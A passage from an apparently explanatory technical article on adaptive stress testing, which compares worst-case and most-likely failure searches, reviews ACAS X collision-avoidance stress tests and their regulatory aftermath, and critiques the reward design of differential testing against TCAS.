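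Requirements that join different quantities with "or" cause another difficulty. Ernst and colleagues test a requirement that either the speed stays below 80 for ten seconds or the engine exceeds 4,500 revolutions per minute at some point. If the speed margin is 5 and the engine margin is 300, the robustness is the larger of the two, 300, and small changes in speed have no effect on it. Measuring engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute would make the engine margin 0.3 and the robustness 5. Robustness can therefore depend on the choice of units, as path densities do.

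Lee and colleagues recognise how similar these algorithms are to their own but say the objectives differ. They write that existing falsification methods look for the failure with the lowest robustness, while AST looks for the most likely one. Their description of existing methods needs a qualification, because the searches by Akazaki, Ernst and Zhang all stop at the first violation they find, which may be neither the worst failure nor the most likely. To find the worst failure, a search has to continue after finding a violation.

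### The worst gusts and the most likely gusts

In the gust example, a worst failure exists only if the wind is limited, because a stronger gust always pushes the vehicle farther. Suppose no gust can exceed 3 in either direction. This limit removes the outer 0.3 percent of each gust's distribution and leaves the ratios between the remaining densities unchanged. The robustness is 6 minus the sum of the gusts.

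The worst failure is then 3, 3, 3, with a robustness of −3 and a log density of −16.26. The most likely failure is still 2, 2, 2, with a robustness of 0 and a log density of −8.76. A sum of exactly 6 counts as a failure because the requirement is a sum below 6. The log densities differ by 7.5, so the worst failure has a density about 1,800 times lower.

For runs that do not fail, the robustness here equals the miss distance in the AST reward. After a failure, the robustness goes below zero and the reward no longer includes the miss distance. AST gives every failure the same event reward, however severe, so it tends to return failures that only just happen. The path 2, 2, 2 reaches the limit exactly because any extra push would make it less likely without increasing the event reward.

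If testers care about severity, they can narrow the failure event. The table shows the most likely gusts for several minimum amounts of drift.

| Minimum drift | Most likely gusts | Robustness | Density compared with 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | the same |
| 7 | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | −1 | about 9 times lower |
| 8 | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | −2 | about 106 times lower |
| 9 | 3, 3, 3 | −3 | about 1,800 times lower |

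A tester who considers a drift of 6 a nuisance and a drift of 8 a disaster can run AST with a threshold of 8. With a threshold of 9, the two objectives give the same answer because only one path still counts as a failure. In a real simulator, each row would need its own search.

### What likelihood adds

The worst failure in the gust example depends on the limit. If the tester allows gusts of up to 5, the worst failure becomes 5, 5, 5, with a density about 5 × 10¹³ times lower than that of 2, 2, 2. The most likely failure is 2, 2, 2 for any limit of 2 or more. A limit is a crude disturbance model, with all values inside the range equally acceptable and all values outside it impossible. This can be a problem in traffic, because any realistic range of steering angles for an oncoming car includes the last-moment swerve that no driver could avoid.

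Ranking failures by robustness puts that swerve near the top because the collision is violent. A collision caused by the car braking late for a pedestrian may have a much less negative robustness, although engineers can do far more about it. Taking likelihood into account moves the swerve down the ranking because drivers seldom do it.

But a failure's likelihood doesn't show whether the software was at fault. If drivers on a certain road often cross the centre line, AST will report head-on collisions there that no software could prevent. A rare disturbance can also expose a real defect in the software. The ranking separates plausible failures from implausible ones, but engineers still have to work out which of the plausible ones they can fix.

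### When the worst case matters more

Worst-case search needs no probability model, which is an advantage for a new kind of vehicle with no operating record. A tester who does not know how often the vehicle's sensors fail may still know the largest error they can report. Robustness is then a reasonable guide, and a made-up probability distribution could make the results look more precise than they are.

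Likelihood is also the wrong measure for deliberate attacks. Someone who feeds false readings to a sensor can choose three errors of 3 as easily as three errors of 2, so how often such errors occur naturally is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Testers need to know the largest error an attacker can introduce and how much damage it can cause, which is the problem worst-case search addresses.

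Safety requirements can have the same form. If a contract requires the vehicle to withstand any gusts up to 3, a single violation breaks it, however unlikely. The worst failure also shows how large the repair has to be. A robustness of −3 means the vehicle needs more than 3 extra units of room to be safe against every permitted set of gusts. The most likely failure doesn't show this. If engineers add 0.1 units of room after seeing 2, 2, 2, that path becomes safe, but gusts of 2.04 each still cause a failure and are only slightly less likely.

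These benefits depend on finding the true worst case, which is easy for the gusts but hard for most systems. In the transmission tests, the searches sometimes found no violation even though one existed.

### A setting between the two

Testers can also weigh severity against plausibility. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train a simulated vehicle to interfere with the car under test at intersections, at merges and on highways. The tester sets an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. At each step, the vehicle's reward is sin(α) times a score for disrupting the other car plus cos(α) times a score for driving efficiently, with further terms for collisions and for abrupt or improper driving. Raising α from 0 to 90 degrees shifts the vehicle from mostly driving efficiently to mostly obstructing the other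 car. The network that controls the vehicle takes α as an input, so it only has to be trained once to cover every setting.

This method has no probability model. It uses scores for efficient and proper driving instead, which reflect what the designers consider normal driving rather than how often real drivers behave in a given way.

Suppose the same weighting is applied to the gusts, with the size of the gust as the disruption score and its log density as the plausibility score. The best gust at every step is then the tangent of α. The gusts reach 2 at about 63 degrees and 3 at about 72, so the range from the most likely failure to the worst covers only about 8 of the 90 degrees. A tester who set α to the halfway point, 45 degrees, would get gusts of 1, 1, 1 and see no failures. The AST reward has the same problem when its penalty for a miss is too small.

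### A wrong disturbance model

The main objection to AST's objective is that the ranking is only as good as the disturbance model. The gust example allows an exact test of this objection. Suppose the testers assume a standard deviation of 1 for all three gusts, but the third gust really has a standard deviation of 2. This calculation omits the limit of 3 because AST does not need it.

When the gusts are independent and normally distributed, the most likely failure divides the required drift among them in proportion to their variances. The variances are now 1, 1 and 4, so the most likely failure has gusts of 1, 1 and 4. This path has about 4.5 times the density of 2, 2, 2 under the correct model, but only about one-twentieth of it under the testers' model. The testers would therefore report a steady wind as the main danger, although a strong last gust is more likely to cause a failure.

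The reported path, 2, 2, 2, is still a plausible failure. Its density under the correct model is about 277 times that of 3, 3, 3, so the search has at least avoided the extreme case. The error has a larger effect on the probability of failure, which is about one run in 3,800 under the assumed model and about one in 140 under the correct one. The assumed model therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of 27.

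The next table repeats the calculation for other errors. In the fourth row, each pair of gusts has a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, so a push to the right tends to come with others to the right. The last row replaces the normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, which is also bell-shaped but makes very large values much more common.

| Correct disturbance model | Most likely failure | Density of 2, 2, 2 divided by density of 3, 3, 3 |
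|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2, 2, 2 | 1,800 |
| Third gust has a standard deviation of 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 277 |
| Third gust has a standard deviation of 0.5 | 2.67, 2.67, 0.67 | 3.3 million |
| Gusts have a correlation of 0.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 43 |
| Cauchy distribution | 5.6, 0.2, 0.2, in any order | 8 |

The path 2, 2, 2 is more likely than 3, 3, 3 in every row, but the ratio varies widely. The worst case, 3, 3, 3, is 1,800 times less likely when gusts are independent and only 43 times less likely when they are correlated. If AST assumes independence when gusts are correlated, it finds the most likely failure under the wrong model. This can happen in practice because successive gusts of wind, and successive errors from one sensor, are often similar.

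Under a normal distribution, three moderate gusts are far more likely than a single enormous one, but the reverse is true under a Cauchy distribution, where nearly all of the drift comes from one gust. Engineers would respond differently to these two failures, perhaps with better steering correction for a steady wind and more grip for a sudden blow. The two distributions differ most in how common they make extreme values, and a limited set of measurements contains few of these.

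Testers who record the disturbances in a failing run can recalculate its density under several models without running the simulator again. Recalculating would show that 2, 2, 2 loses much of its advantage over 3, 3, 3 when the tails are heavy, but it would not reveal a single gust of 5.6 if the original search never produced one. To find that gust, they would have to run the search again under the heavy-tailed model.

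If the limit of 3 is correct, none of these errors affects the worst case, which is 3, 3, 3 in every row. But if the third gust can actually reach 6, the worst failure is 3, 3, 6, with a robustness of −6 instead of −3. If the tester sets the limit for every gust at 1.9, the largest possible drift is 5.7, so a worst-case search would correctly find no failure within that limit, even though the wind can still push the vehicle past 6.

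## ACAS X: searching for near mid-air collisions

Adaptive stress testing was first tried on ACAS X. Lee and colleagues reported the results in 2015, and their 2020 journal article *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives the same results with a fuller account of the failures. Both studies used prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### What the system asks of a pilot

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and onboard collision avoidance equipment is a last resort for when that fails. The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their automatic replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. The United States has required TCAS II, the main version, on certain commercial aircraft since 1993 (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and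 PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

Pilots can receive two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory points out a nearby aircraft, and pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre because of it alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical rate, and pilots are trained to obey it immediately. Neither TCAS II nor the version of ACAS X in these tests tells pilots to turn.

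A typical resolution advisory comes 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. If it calls for a climb, the pilot should accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, then hold that rate. A later advisory can increase the climb rate to 2,500 feet per minute, with a harder acceleration, or reverse the climb into a descent. At the standard rates, an aircraft in level flight needs about 5.5 seconds to gain 100 feet once its pilot starts to respond. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to start, the aircraft gains those 100 feet more than 10 seconds after the advisory.

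TCAS II and ACAS X give nearly the same advisories but choose them differently. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), TCAS II mainly estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest and issues an advisory when that time falls below a threshold. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, uses a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position and velocity. It combines a precomputed table of costs with calculations made during the flight, and issues an advisory when the estimated risk justifies one.

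When both aircraft carry such equipment, the two units exchange messages so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other chooses the opposite. If both choose at the same moment and their choices clash, the unit with the higher transponder address switches.

Near mid-air collisions remain possible with any design because sensors make errors, pilots take time to react, and a system that warned early enough to prevent every conflict would give far too many warnings. Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which about 0.3 percent of the near mid-air collisions that would have happened without ACAS X still happened with it. They wanted to know what those remaining cases looked like.

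### The simulated encounter

The simulator advanced an encounter one second at a time, for up to 50 seconds. Each aircraft carried its own copy of the ACAS X prototype, version 0.8.5. The search could not access the program's internal state, so it used the tree of random seeds described earlier.

Lee and colleagues drew starting positions, speeds and headings for two aircraft from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, which was fitted to a large body of radar data covering the whole US airspace. One part of the model describes how the two aircraft are positioned at their closest approach, and another describes how pilots' commands change over time. The researchers chose starts that were realistic but also likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and they held each start fixed during its search.

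This choice affects what "most likely" means. The path likelihood covers only what happens after the start, not how likely the starting arrangement of aircraft is, so a search returns the most likely failure from that one arrangement. A likely path from a very unusual start can therefore score higher than a less likely path from a common one.

The sensors gave each program noise-free readings of its own aircraft's vertical rate, altitude, heading and height above the ground, and of the other aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. The search therefore could not find failures caused by sensor error, which is one of the reasons near mid-air collisions cannot be eliminated.

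Pilots were the only source of randomness. At each step, the encounter model gave the probabilities of each pilot's intended commands for airspeed, vertical rate and turn rate. A 50-second encounter between two aircraft could involve up to 300 of these commands.

Once an advisory appeared, a fixed rule determined the pilot's vertical rate. The pilot flew as originally intended for 5 seconds, then followed the advisory exactly. If the advisory was strengthened or reversed, the pilot followed the old one for 3 more seconds before switching. Turns and airspeed changes remained random, and the search could still choose them while the pilot was following an advisory.

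The search thus fully controlled both pilots until 5 seconds after their first advisories. Many of the failures it found came from what it did in those 5 seconds.

### Two aircraft

Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting conditions with two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision from 18. For the other 82, the search returned a path without a failure, which does not prove that no failure was reachable.

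An adversary controlling both pilots caused a failure from 18 percent of the starts, which had been chosen to be dangerous. The 18 percent is therefore not a failure rate for ACAS X.

The number of simulation runs used to find the 18 failures is also unclear. The procedure in the 2015 paper starts a new search at each step, so with 2,000 iterations per search, one start could total 100,000 runs. The journal article describes a single search of 2,000 runs per start but reports the same count of 18 and the same example encounters. Depending on the procedure, the 100 starts took 200,000 runs or as many as 10 million.

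Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand, a task that later work automated. They found several recurring patterns:

- The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot has not yet responded to the first advisory.
- One aircraft turns unusually fast, which shortens the time left before the aircraft meet.
- A pilot accelerates hard in the wrong direction during the 5-second delay, then complies.
- Two aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbs or descends towards the other.

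Most of the failures had more than one of these causes. In the published example of a fast turn, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues judged that combination very unlikely in real operations, yet its density under the model was higher than that of the altitude-crossing example. The comparison is only rough because the encounters differ in length, but the model's score did not obviously agree with the experts' judgment.

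### Crossing in altitude during the delay

A correct instruction can become dangerous while the pilot is still reacting. In a simplified case, aircraft A is 100 feet above aircraft B and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while B flies level. Because A is higher, the sensible instruction is for A to climb.

During the 5-second delay, A descends another 125 feet, to 25 feet below B. Its pilot then begins to pull up, but the aircraft needs about 3 seconds to stop descending and loses another 39 feet, so at its lowest it is 64 feet below B. It then climbs, passes through B's altitude again about 12 seconds after the advisory, and is 100 feet above B only after 16 seconds.

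For those 16 seconds, the vertical gap never exceeds 100 feet, so the encounter becomes a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally during that time. If they are still 20 seconds apart when the advisory appears, they pass with almost 200 feet of vertical separation. In this case, the altitude crossing therefore leads to a near mid-air collision only if something also shortens the time available.

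The encounter that the search found had both elements. The two aircraft were flying between 2,000 and 2,800 feet and turning towards each other, which brought them together sooner. Aircraft 1 had changed its vertical rate twice before it received an advisory. It was then told to climb, and aircraft 2 was told to stop climbing and then to descend. The aircraft crossed in altitude before pilot 1 responded, so aircraft 1 began its climb from below aircraft 2.

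Each pilot was now following an instruction that took their aircraft towards the other. ACAS X reversed both advisories, to a descent for aircraft 1 and a climb for aircraft 2, but the pilots kept following the old ones for another 3 seconds. If two aircraft are approaching each other vertically at 1,500 feet per minute each, they lose 150 feet of separation in that time. ACAS X then issued stronger advisories, but they came too late, and the near mid-air collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

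No sensor failed in this encounter, and both pilots complied exactly as the rule required. The program chose a direction that suited the altitudes at the time of the advisory, but the pilots acted on it after those altitudes had changed. Lee and colleagues could identify this sequence because they could replay the failing path second by second. A failure rate from random sampling would have included the encounter but not shown why it happened.

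### Three aircraft with the same instruction

For three aircraft, Lee and colleagues generated starting conditions with a simpler model, called the Star model. It places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading towards the centre, far enough out that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. It draws speeds, altitudes and vertical rates uniformly from set ranges. The search used 1,000 iterations per start, half as many as for two aircraft, and found near mid-air collisions from 25 of 100 starts.

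This does not show how much more dangerous a third aircraft is, because the starting conditions and search budgets differed. Lee and colleagues do expect encounters with three aircraft to be harder, since there is less empty space to move into. In one example, an aircraft had a second aircraft below it and a third descending towards it from above. ACAS X instructed the middle aircraft's pilot to cross the altitude of one of the others rather than stay between them, and a near mid-air collision followed after 39 seconds. In 2015, Lee and colleagues called this scenario somewhat unfair as a test, and in the later article they doubted that any satisfactory way out existed.

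Another group of failures exposed a weakness in the coordination messages, which set directions for two aircraft at a time. This normally works for three aircraft as well. The highest climbs, the lowest descends, and the middle one, which receives conflicting messages from the other two, stays level.

The system fails if all three aircraft are in the middle position at once. Suppose the messages between A and B require A to climb and B to descend, those between B and C require B to climb and C to descend, and those between C and A require C to climb and A to descend. Each aircraft is then required both to climb and to descend, so none is free to do either.

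This circle could not form if each pair moved apart according to its current altitudes, because three different altitudes always have a highest and a lowest. For it to form, at least one pair must be directed to cross altitudes, or the order of the altitudes must change between messages. In the published example, one aircraft was told to descend, another to climb, and the third to climb through another aircraft's altitude. All three then received a "multi-threat" advisory to follow the same vertical rate.

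The pilots complied, so the aircraft kept approaching each other horizontally without gaining vertical separation, and a near mid-air collision occurred after 38 seconds. The failure did not require a violent maneuver by any pilot.

Lee and colleagues showed these cases to the ACAS X developers and learned that the problem was already known. Such deadlocks are very rare, but they can occur whenever three aircraft coordinate in pairs, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on them. The search found this design weakness without prior information about it, which is good evidence that it can find such failures, but weaker evidence that it adds to what a well-resourced team already knows.

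The choice of starting conditions also limited what the search could find. The two-aircraft study found failures involving fast turns but the three-aircraft study did not, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the Star model. When a type of failure is missing from the results, the encounter model can be as much the reason as the software.

### Comparison with random sampling

Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo sampling and kept the run with the highest reward from each. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, rather than the same number of runs, because the tree search spends part of its time on its own calculations. They tested both methods on 100 two-aircraft starting conditions, with time limits ranging up to about 2,500 seconds.

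The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the limit increased, while direct sampling found none at any limit. The tree search's best paths also had a higher average reward, so it did better even when neither method reached a failure.

The result is convincing but limited, because direct sampling is the weakest reasonable baseline and performs very poorly when failures are this rare. Lee and colleagues mention two stronger methods in the same article. Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common and then corrects for the change. The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution towards the runs that came closest to failure, and researchers had already used it to estimate aircraft collision risk in 2016. Lee and colleagues argue that these methods do not exploit the step-by-step structure of the problem, but they did not test this claim against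 either method.

A comparison with a falsification tool would have been useful too. An optimiser that only minimised the distance between the aircraft might have found failures from more than 18 starts, though probably less probable failures. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the tree search and how much from having any guidance. It is also unknown whether the paths found were the most likely failures, because nobody knew the most likely failure for any of the starts.

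### What the simulation left out

Several of the failures required manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. If a pilot told to climb instead pushes the aircraft hard downwards for 5 seconds before complying, the software has very little time to recover. ACAS X resolved most encounters in which a pilot at first moved against the advisory, and those that ended in failure usually required an aggressive manoeuvre.

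The simulator also had no traffic advisories, which in a real cockpit normally come well before a resolution advisory. They warn a pilot that another aircraft is nearby, making the pilot less likely to climb or descend into it. Lee and colleagues conclude that sudden manoeuvres of this kind are even rarer in reality than their model predicts. The encounter model was fitted to real flights, but the simulation did not adjust the probabilities of a pilot's commands once a warning would have sounded.

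A plausible failure does not always need to be fixed. The developers could make ACAS X intervene earlier whenever two aircraft are about to pass at different altitudes, in case one of them suddenly maneuvers. This would prevent some of the failures found in the search, but it would also interrupt many flights that were never in danger. Lee and colleagues leave the decision to the designers, who have to weigh the likelihood of each scenario against the disruption from extra alerts.

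Assuming perfect compliance, by contrast, makes encounters look safer than they are. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, 65 percent of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70 percent with advisories to descend, with lower rates near the ground. If the two pilots in an encounter act independently, both comply only about 46 percent of the time.

The stress tests modeled pilots who always obey an advisory after a fixed delay, so no search could return a failure caused by a pilot ignoring one. The published failures are the most likely ones only under that assumption. Ignoring an advisory is common, while the fast turns and sudden dives that the search returned are rare, so a more realistic pilot model might well have made non-compliance the most likely cause of failure.

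### What the developers did with the findings

Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X team to guide development and help assess the remaining risk. On 20 September 2018, RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the next standard. Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the certification case, the evidence behind that decision.

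This account comes from researchers on the team that validated ACAS X. Some worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which both helped to develop or assess the system. They do not name any software change that resulted from a newly discovered encounter. The clearest case of a problem being fixed is the deadlock between three aircraft, which the developers already knew about.

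The 18 and 25 failures also came from an early prototype. Later studies, including the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, used version 0.10.3. The approved standard came after that version, so the counts cannot be applied to equipment in service.

### Approval and use in 2025 and 2026

Approval took several years after the standard was ready. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation by an FAA official (Maggard, 2023), lists an FAA equipment specification for ACAS Xa that took effect in February 2020. The agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but as of September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval under the ACAS Xa specification, and European rules did not allow the system.

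By November 2024, the FAA listed ACAS Xa and three versions of TCAS II as the variants that aircraft may use in US airspace. According to a May 2026 article on the International Federation of Airworthiness website, European approval came in March 2025, and ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. In July 2025, however, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) published a description of ACAS X as still being tested there. The two accounts may concern different versions of ACAS X, since a helicopter version, ACAS Xr, was still in development in January 2026.

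A collision between a regional jet and a US Army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025 drew new attention to the system. It killed 67 people, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The jet carried TCAS II. Its pilots received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because TCAS II does not issue them to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground. The limit is meant to reduce unnecessary alerts, and the equipment worked as designed.

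Wagner reports that when investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) simulated the same flight with ACAS Xa, the traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier. But ACAS Xa has the same height limits as TCAS II, so it would not have given a resolution advisory either. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. None of the failure patterns that Lee and colleagues describe involves this limit, although it can leave pilots without an instruction even when everyone flies normally.

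The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that operators retrofit it to existing ones. In February 2026, the NTSB told the leaders of two House committees that the proposed ALERT Act would not implement many of its recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The bill would set up a committee to consider ACAS X requirements for selected aircraft, which the NTSB considered insufficient.

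The ROTOR Act passed the Senate in December 2025 but failed in the House, which passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in March 2026. The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reported that in early June 2026, negotiators from both chambers were still debating how to require either ACAS X or equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, or both. Operators could expect at least a requirement for the receivers, and possibly one for ACAS X.

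## ACAS X against TCAS: failures in one system but not the other

The FAA developed ACAS X to replace TCAS II, so it needed to know both how ACAS X fails on its own and how the two systems compare. Lee and colleagues reproduce a table of results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulation studies comparing TCAS II version 7.1 with ACAS Xa version 0.10.3. ACAS Xa did better on every measure in the table.

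| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, radar-based US model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| The same, second set of encounters | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| The same, third set of encounters | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Alerts to aircraft flying level exactly 500 feet apart in altitude | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
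| Encounters in which the aircraft cross in altitude | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Advisories that reverse direction | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gain is largest in the third set. Near mid-air collisions are more than 100 times as common there as in the first set, so the third set evidently contains unusually dangerous encounters.

These averages can improve even if ACAS X introduces new failures. If each encounter in the first row counts equally, TCAS had about 1,298 near mid-air collisions and ACAS X about 1,039, or 259 fewer. ACAS X might have prevented 259 and caused none, or it might have prevented 600 and caused 341 in encounters that TCAS resolves. The second case would expose some pilots to a danger they do not face today, which the designers might be able to remove without giving up the gains.

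### Two simulators, one list of seeds

Running both systems on random encounters and keeping those in which only ACAS X fails wastes even more runs than ordinary sampling, because a failure in one system alone is rarer than a failure in general. If testers instead ran AST on ACAS X and replayed each failure with TCAS, the search would concentrate on the most likely ACAS X failures, which may be encounters that no system could resolve, such as a sudden dive just before two aircraft pass.

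*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) proposed a search that considers both systems from the start. Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST) runs two copies of the same simulator side by side, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. At each step, the solver chooses one seed and gives it to both copies. The pair still behaves like a single simulator that accepts seeds, so the tree search from the earlier ACAS X work needs no change.

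Only the reward is new. It has five terms:

R = R_E·[1 fails] − d₁·[1 ends safely] − R_E·[2 fails] + d₂·[2 ends safely] + log p₁ + log p₂

Simulator 1 contains the system under test and simulator 2 the baseline. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. R_E is the event reward, d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances, and p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the disturbances drawn in the two simulators. The solver receives each simulator's outcome terms once, when that simulator's run ends, and the log densities at every step before then.

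The terms for simulator 1 are the ordinary AST reward, and the terms for simulator 2 are the same with opposite signs. A near mid-air collision in the ACAS X run therefore adds the event reward, while one in the TCAS run subtracts the same amount. The total reward also increases when the aircraft in the TCAS run pass far apart.

### What the reward favours

Plain AST ranks failures by likelihood alone. In DAST, d₂ also affects the ranking, because it keeps adding to the return after the system under test has failed. An extension of the gust example shows this. An old and a new vehicle meet the same three gusts, and each fails if it drifts 6 metres or more. The old vehicle parks before the third gust, so only the first two move it, while all three can move the new one.

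The most likely way for the new vehicle to fail while the old one stays safe is the gust sequence 2, 2, 2. The new vehicle drifts 6 metres, and the old one drifts 4 metres, 2 short of failure. The reward would be higher if the old vehicle drifted less, so the solver moves some of the wind into the third gust. The table assumes an event reward large enough that a failure of the new vehicle alone earns more than any other outcome.

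| How the reward counts the old vehicle's margin | Best gusts | Density compared with 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2, 2, 2 | the same |
| 1 point per metre | 1.83, 1.83, 2.33 | 8 percent lower |
| 3 points per metre | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | about 2 times lower |
| 1 point per decimetre | 0.33, 0.33, 5.33 | about 4,200 times lower |

Measuring the margin in decimetres makes the search return one enormous gust instead of a steady wind, although the vehicles and the wind model are the same.

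The miss distance was evidently in feet, as in the earlier aircraft tests. Lee and colleagues' published densities for three ACAS X failures range from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, a difference of about 35 in log density. The reward adds the log densities of both simulators, so this difference might change it by about 70 points, the same as an extra 70 feet between the aircraft in the TCAS run. Aircraft that pass safely can be thousands of feet apart, so the search probably favoured encounters where TCAS did very well over those where ACAS X was most likely to fail.

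A worse problem is that the search can miss failures entirely if the event reward is too small. With the margin in metres and an event reward below about 10, the highest-scoring gusts are 0, 0 and 0.5, and neither vehicle fails, because a slight difference between the vehicles in calm weather scores higher than a real failure in strong wind. Plain AST needed an event reward of only 1.5 in the same units. For aircraft, suppose that in one encounter the planes miss by 200 feet under ACAS X and by 5,000 feet under TCAS, and that in another they have a near mid-air collision under ACAS X and miss by 1,000 feet under TCAS. Leaving likelihood aside, the event reward would have to exceed 3,800 for the second encounter to score higher. The published lists of search settings do not include the event reward.

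Testers could avoid both problems by giving a fixed reward whenever the baseline ends the encounter safely, or by capping d₂ at a distance that everyone would accept as safe. The miss distance would still guide the search away from encounters in which both systems fail, but it would no longer affect the choice between encounters that the baseline clearly resolves.

Lee and colleagues also changed the reward for the search they published in 2018. They added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew that this could cause a near mid-air collision and wanted to see other cases. The results therefore deliberately leave out one type of failure that the earlier tests had found. The 2020 article by Lee and colleagues gives the same failure counts without mentioning the penalty.

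### The same seed can produce different disturbances

DAST gives both simulations the same seed so that the two systems face the same situation. This works while the simulations are in the same state, but their states diverge once one system issues an advisory that the other does not. The same seed can then produce different disturbances, because the disturbance model depends on the state. Suppose TCAS issues an advisory 3 seconds before ACAS X does. The aircraft then have different vertical rates in the two runs, and a seed that makes a pilot turn left in one might make the same pilot fly straight in the other. If the turn causes the near mid-air collision, the difference in advisories only partly explains the difference in outcome.

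Lee and colleagues describe this as the seed adapting to the diverging states. That is partly reasonable, since a pilot who has been told to climb may fly differently afterwards, but it is difficult to separate that effect from chance.

Researchers who model epidemics have studied the same problem. They simulate a population with and without a vaccine, using the same random seed, and compare the results. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two runs may match at first but lose most of their correlation after the first difference. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that does nothing. If the program draws one extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number than it did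 in the run without the vaccine, so who falls ill changes for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

In the aircraft simulator, the solver sets a new seed at every step, so an extra draw can shift the remaining random numbers within that second of the encounter but not in the next. The same random number can still lead to a different manoeuvre in a different state.

Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from the base seed and an identifier for the event that uses it. In the aircraft simulator, the identifier could be "turn command of pilot 2 at second 25", and that event would get the same number whatever happened before it. Klein and colleagues used a related scheme, with a separate stream of numbers for each kind of decision, and in some applications needed less than a tenth as many simulations for the same precision. These methods would remove differences caused by the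 order of the draws, so pilots would respond differently to the same number only if their situations differed.

A simpler check would be to record the pilots' turns and speed changes in the failing run and impose them on the TCAS run. If TCAS still resolves the encounter, its advisories explain the difference between the runs, and if it fails too, the pilots' maneuvers do. This would take only one more simulation per failure, but Lee and colleagues do not report doing it.

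The reward partly discourages encounters that TCAS survives only through an improbable manoeuvre, because it includes the likelihood of the baseline's path. In the 2018 version, however, the reward stopped counting both log densities as soon as either system failed. If ACAS X failed at 40 seconds, the TCAS run could continue for another 10 with improbable manoeuvres that did not lower the reward. The 2020 article's reward counts each simulator's likelihood until that simulator's run ends.

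### Both directions

Lee and colleagues first searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran one search from each of 2,700 starting conditions for two aircraft, with 3,000 iterations per search. Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as plain AST, for a total of 8,100 processor-hours. They kept the ten paths with the highest return from each search instead of only the best, which gave 27,000 paths. They then swapped the systems to look for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not.

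| System under test | Baseline | Starting conditions | Paths kept | Paths with a near mid-air collision | Starting conditions that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 2,700 | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 2,700 | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that TCAS had 39.3 percent more near mid-air collisions than ACAS X, and find it reassuring that this agrees with earlier studies based on random sampling. The number of starting conditions that led to a failure is a better basis for comparison. A tree search returns repeatedly to its most promising branches, so several of its ten best paths can be nearly the same encounter with a few seconds changed. ACAS X had 2.8 failing paths per failing start and TCAS had 1.8, so counting paths gives extra weight to the few starts from which ACAS X failed in many similar ways.

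TCAS failed alone from 22 starting conditions and ACAS X from 10, a ratio of 2.2, but these numbers are small. If the two systems were equally likely to fail alone, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time.

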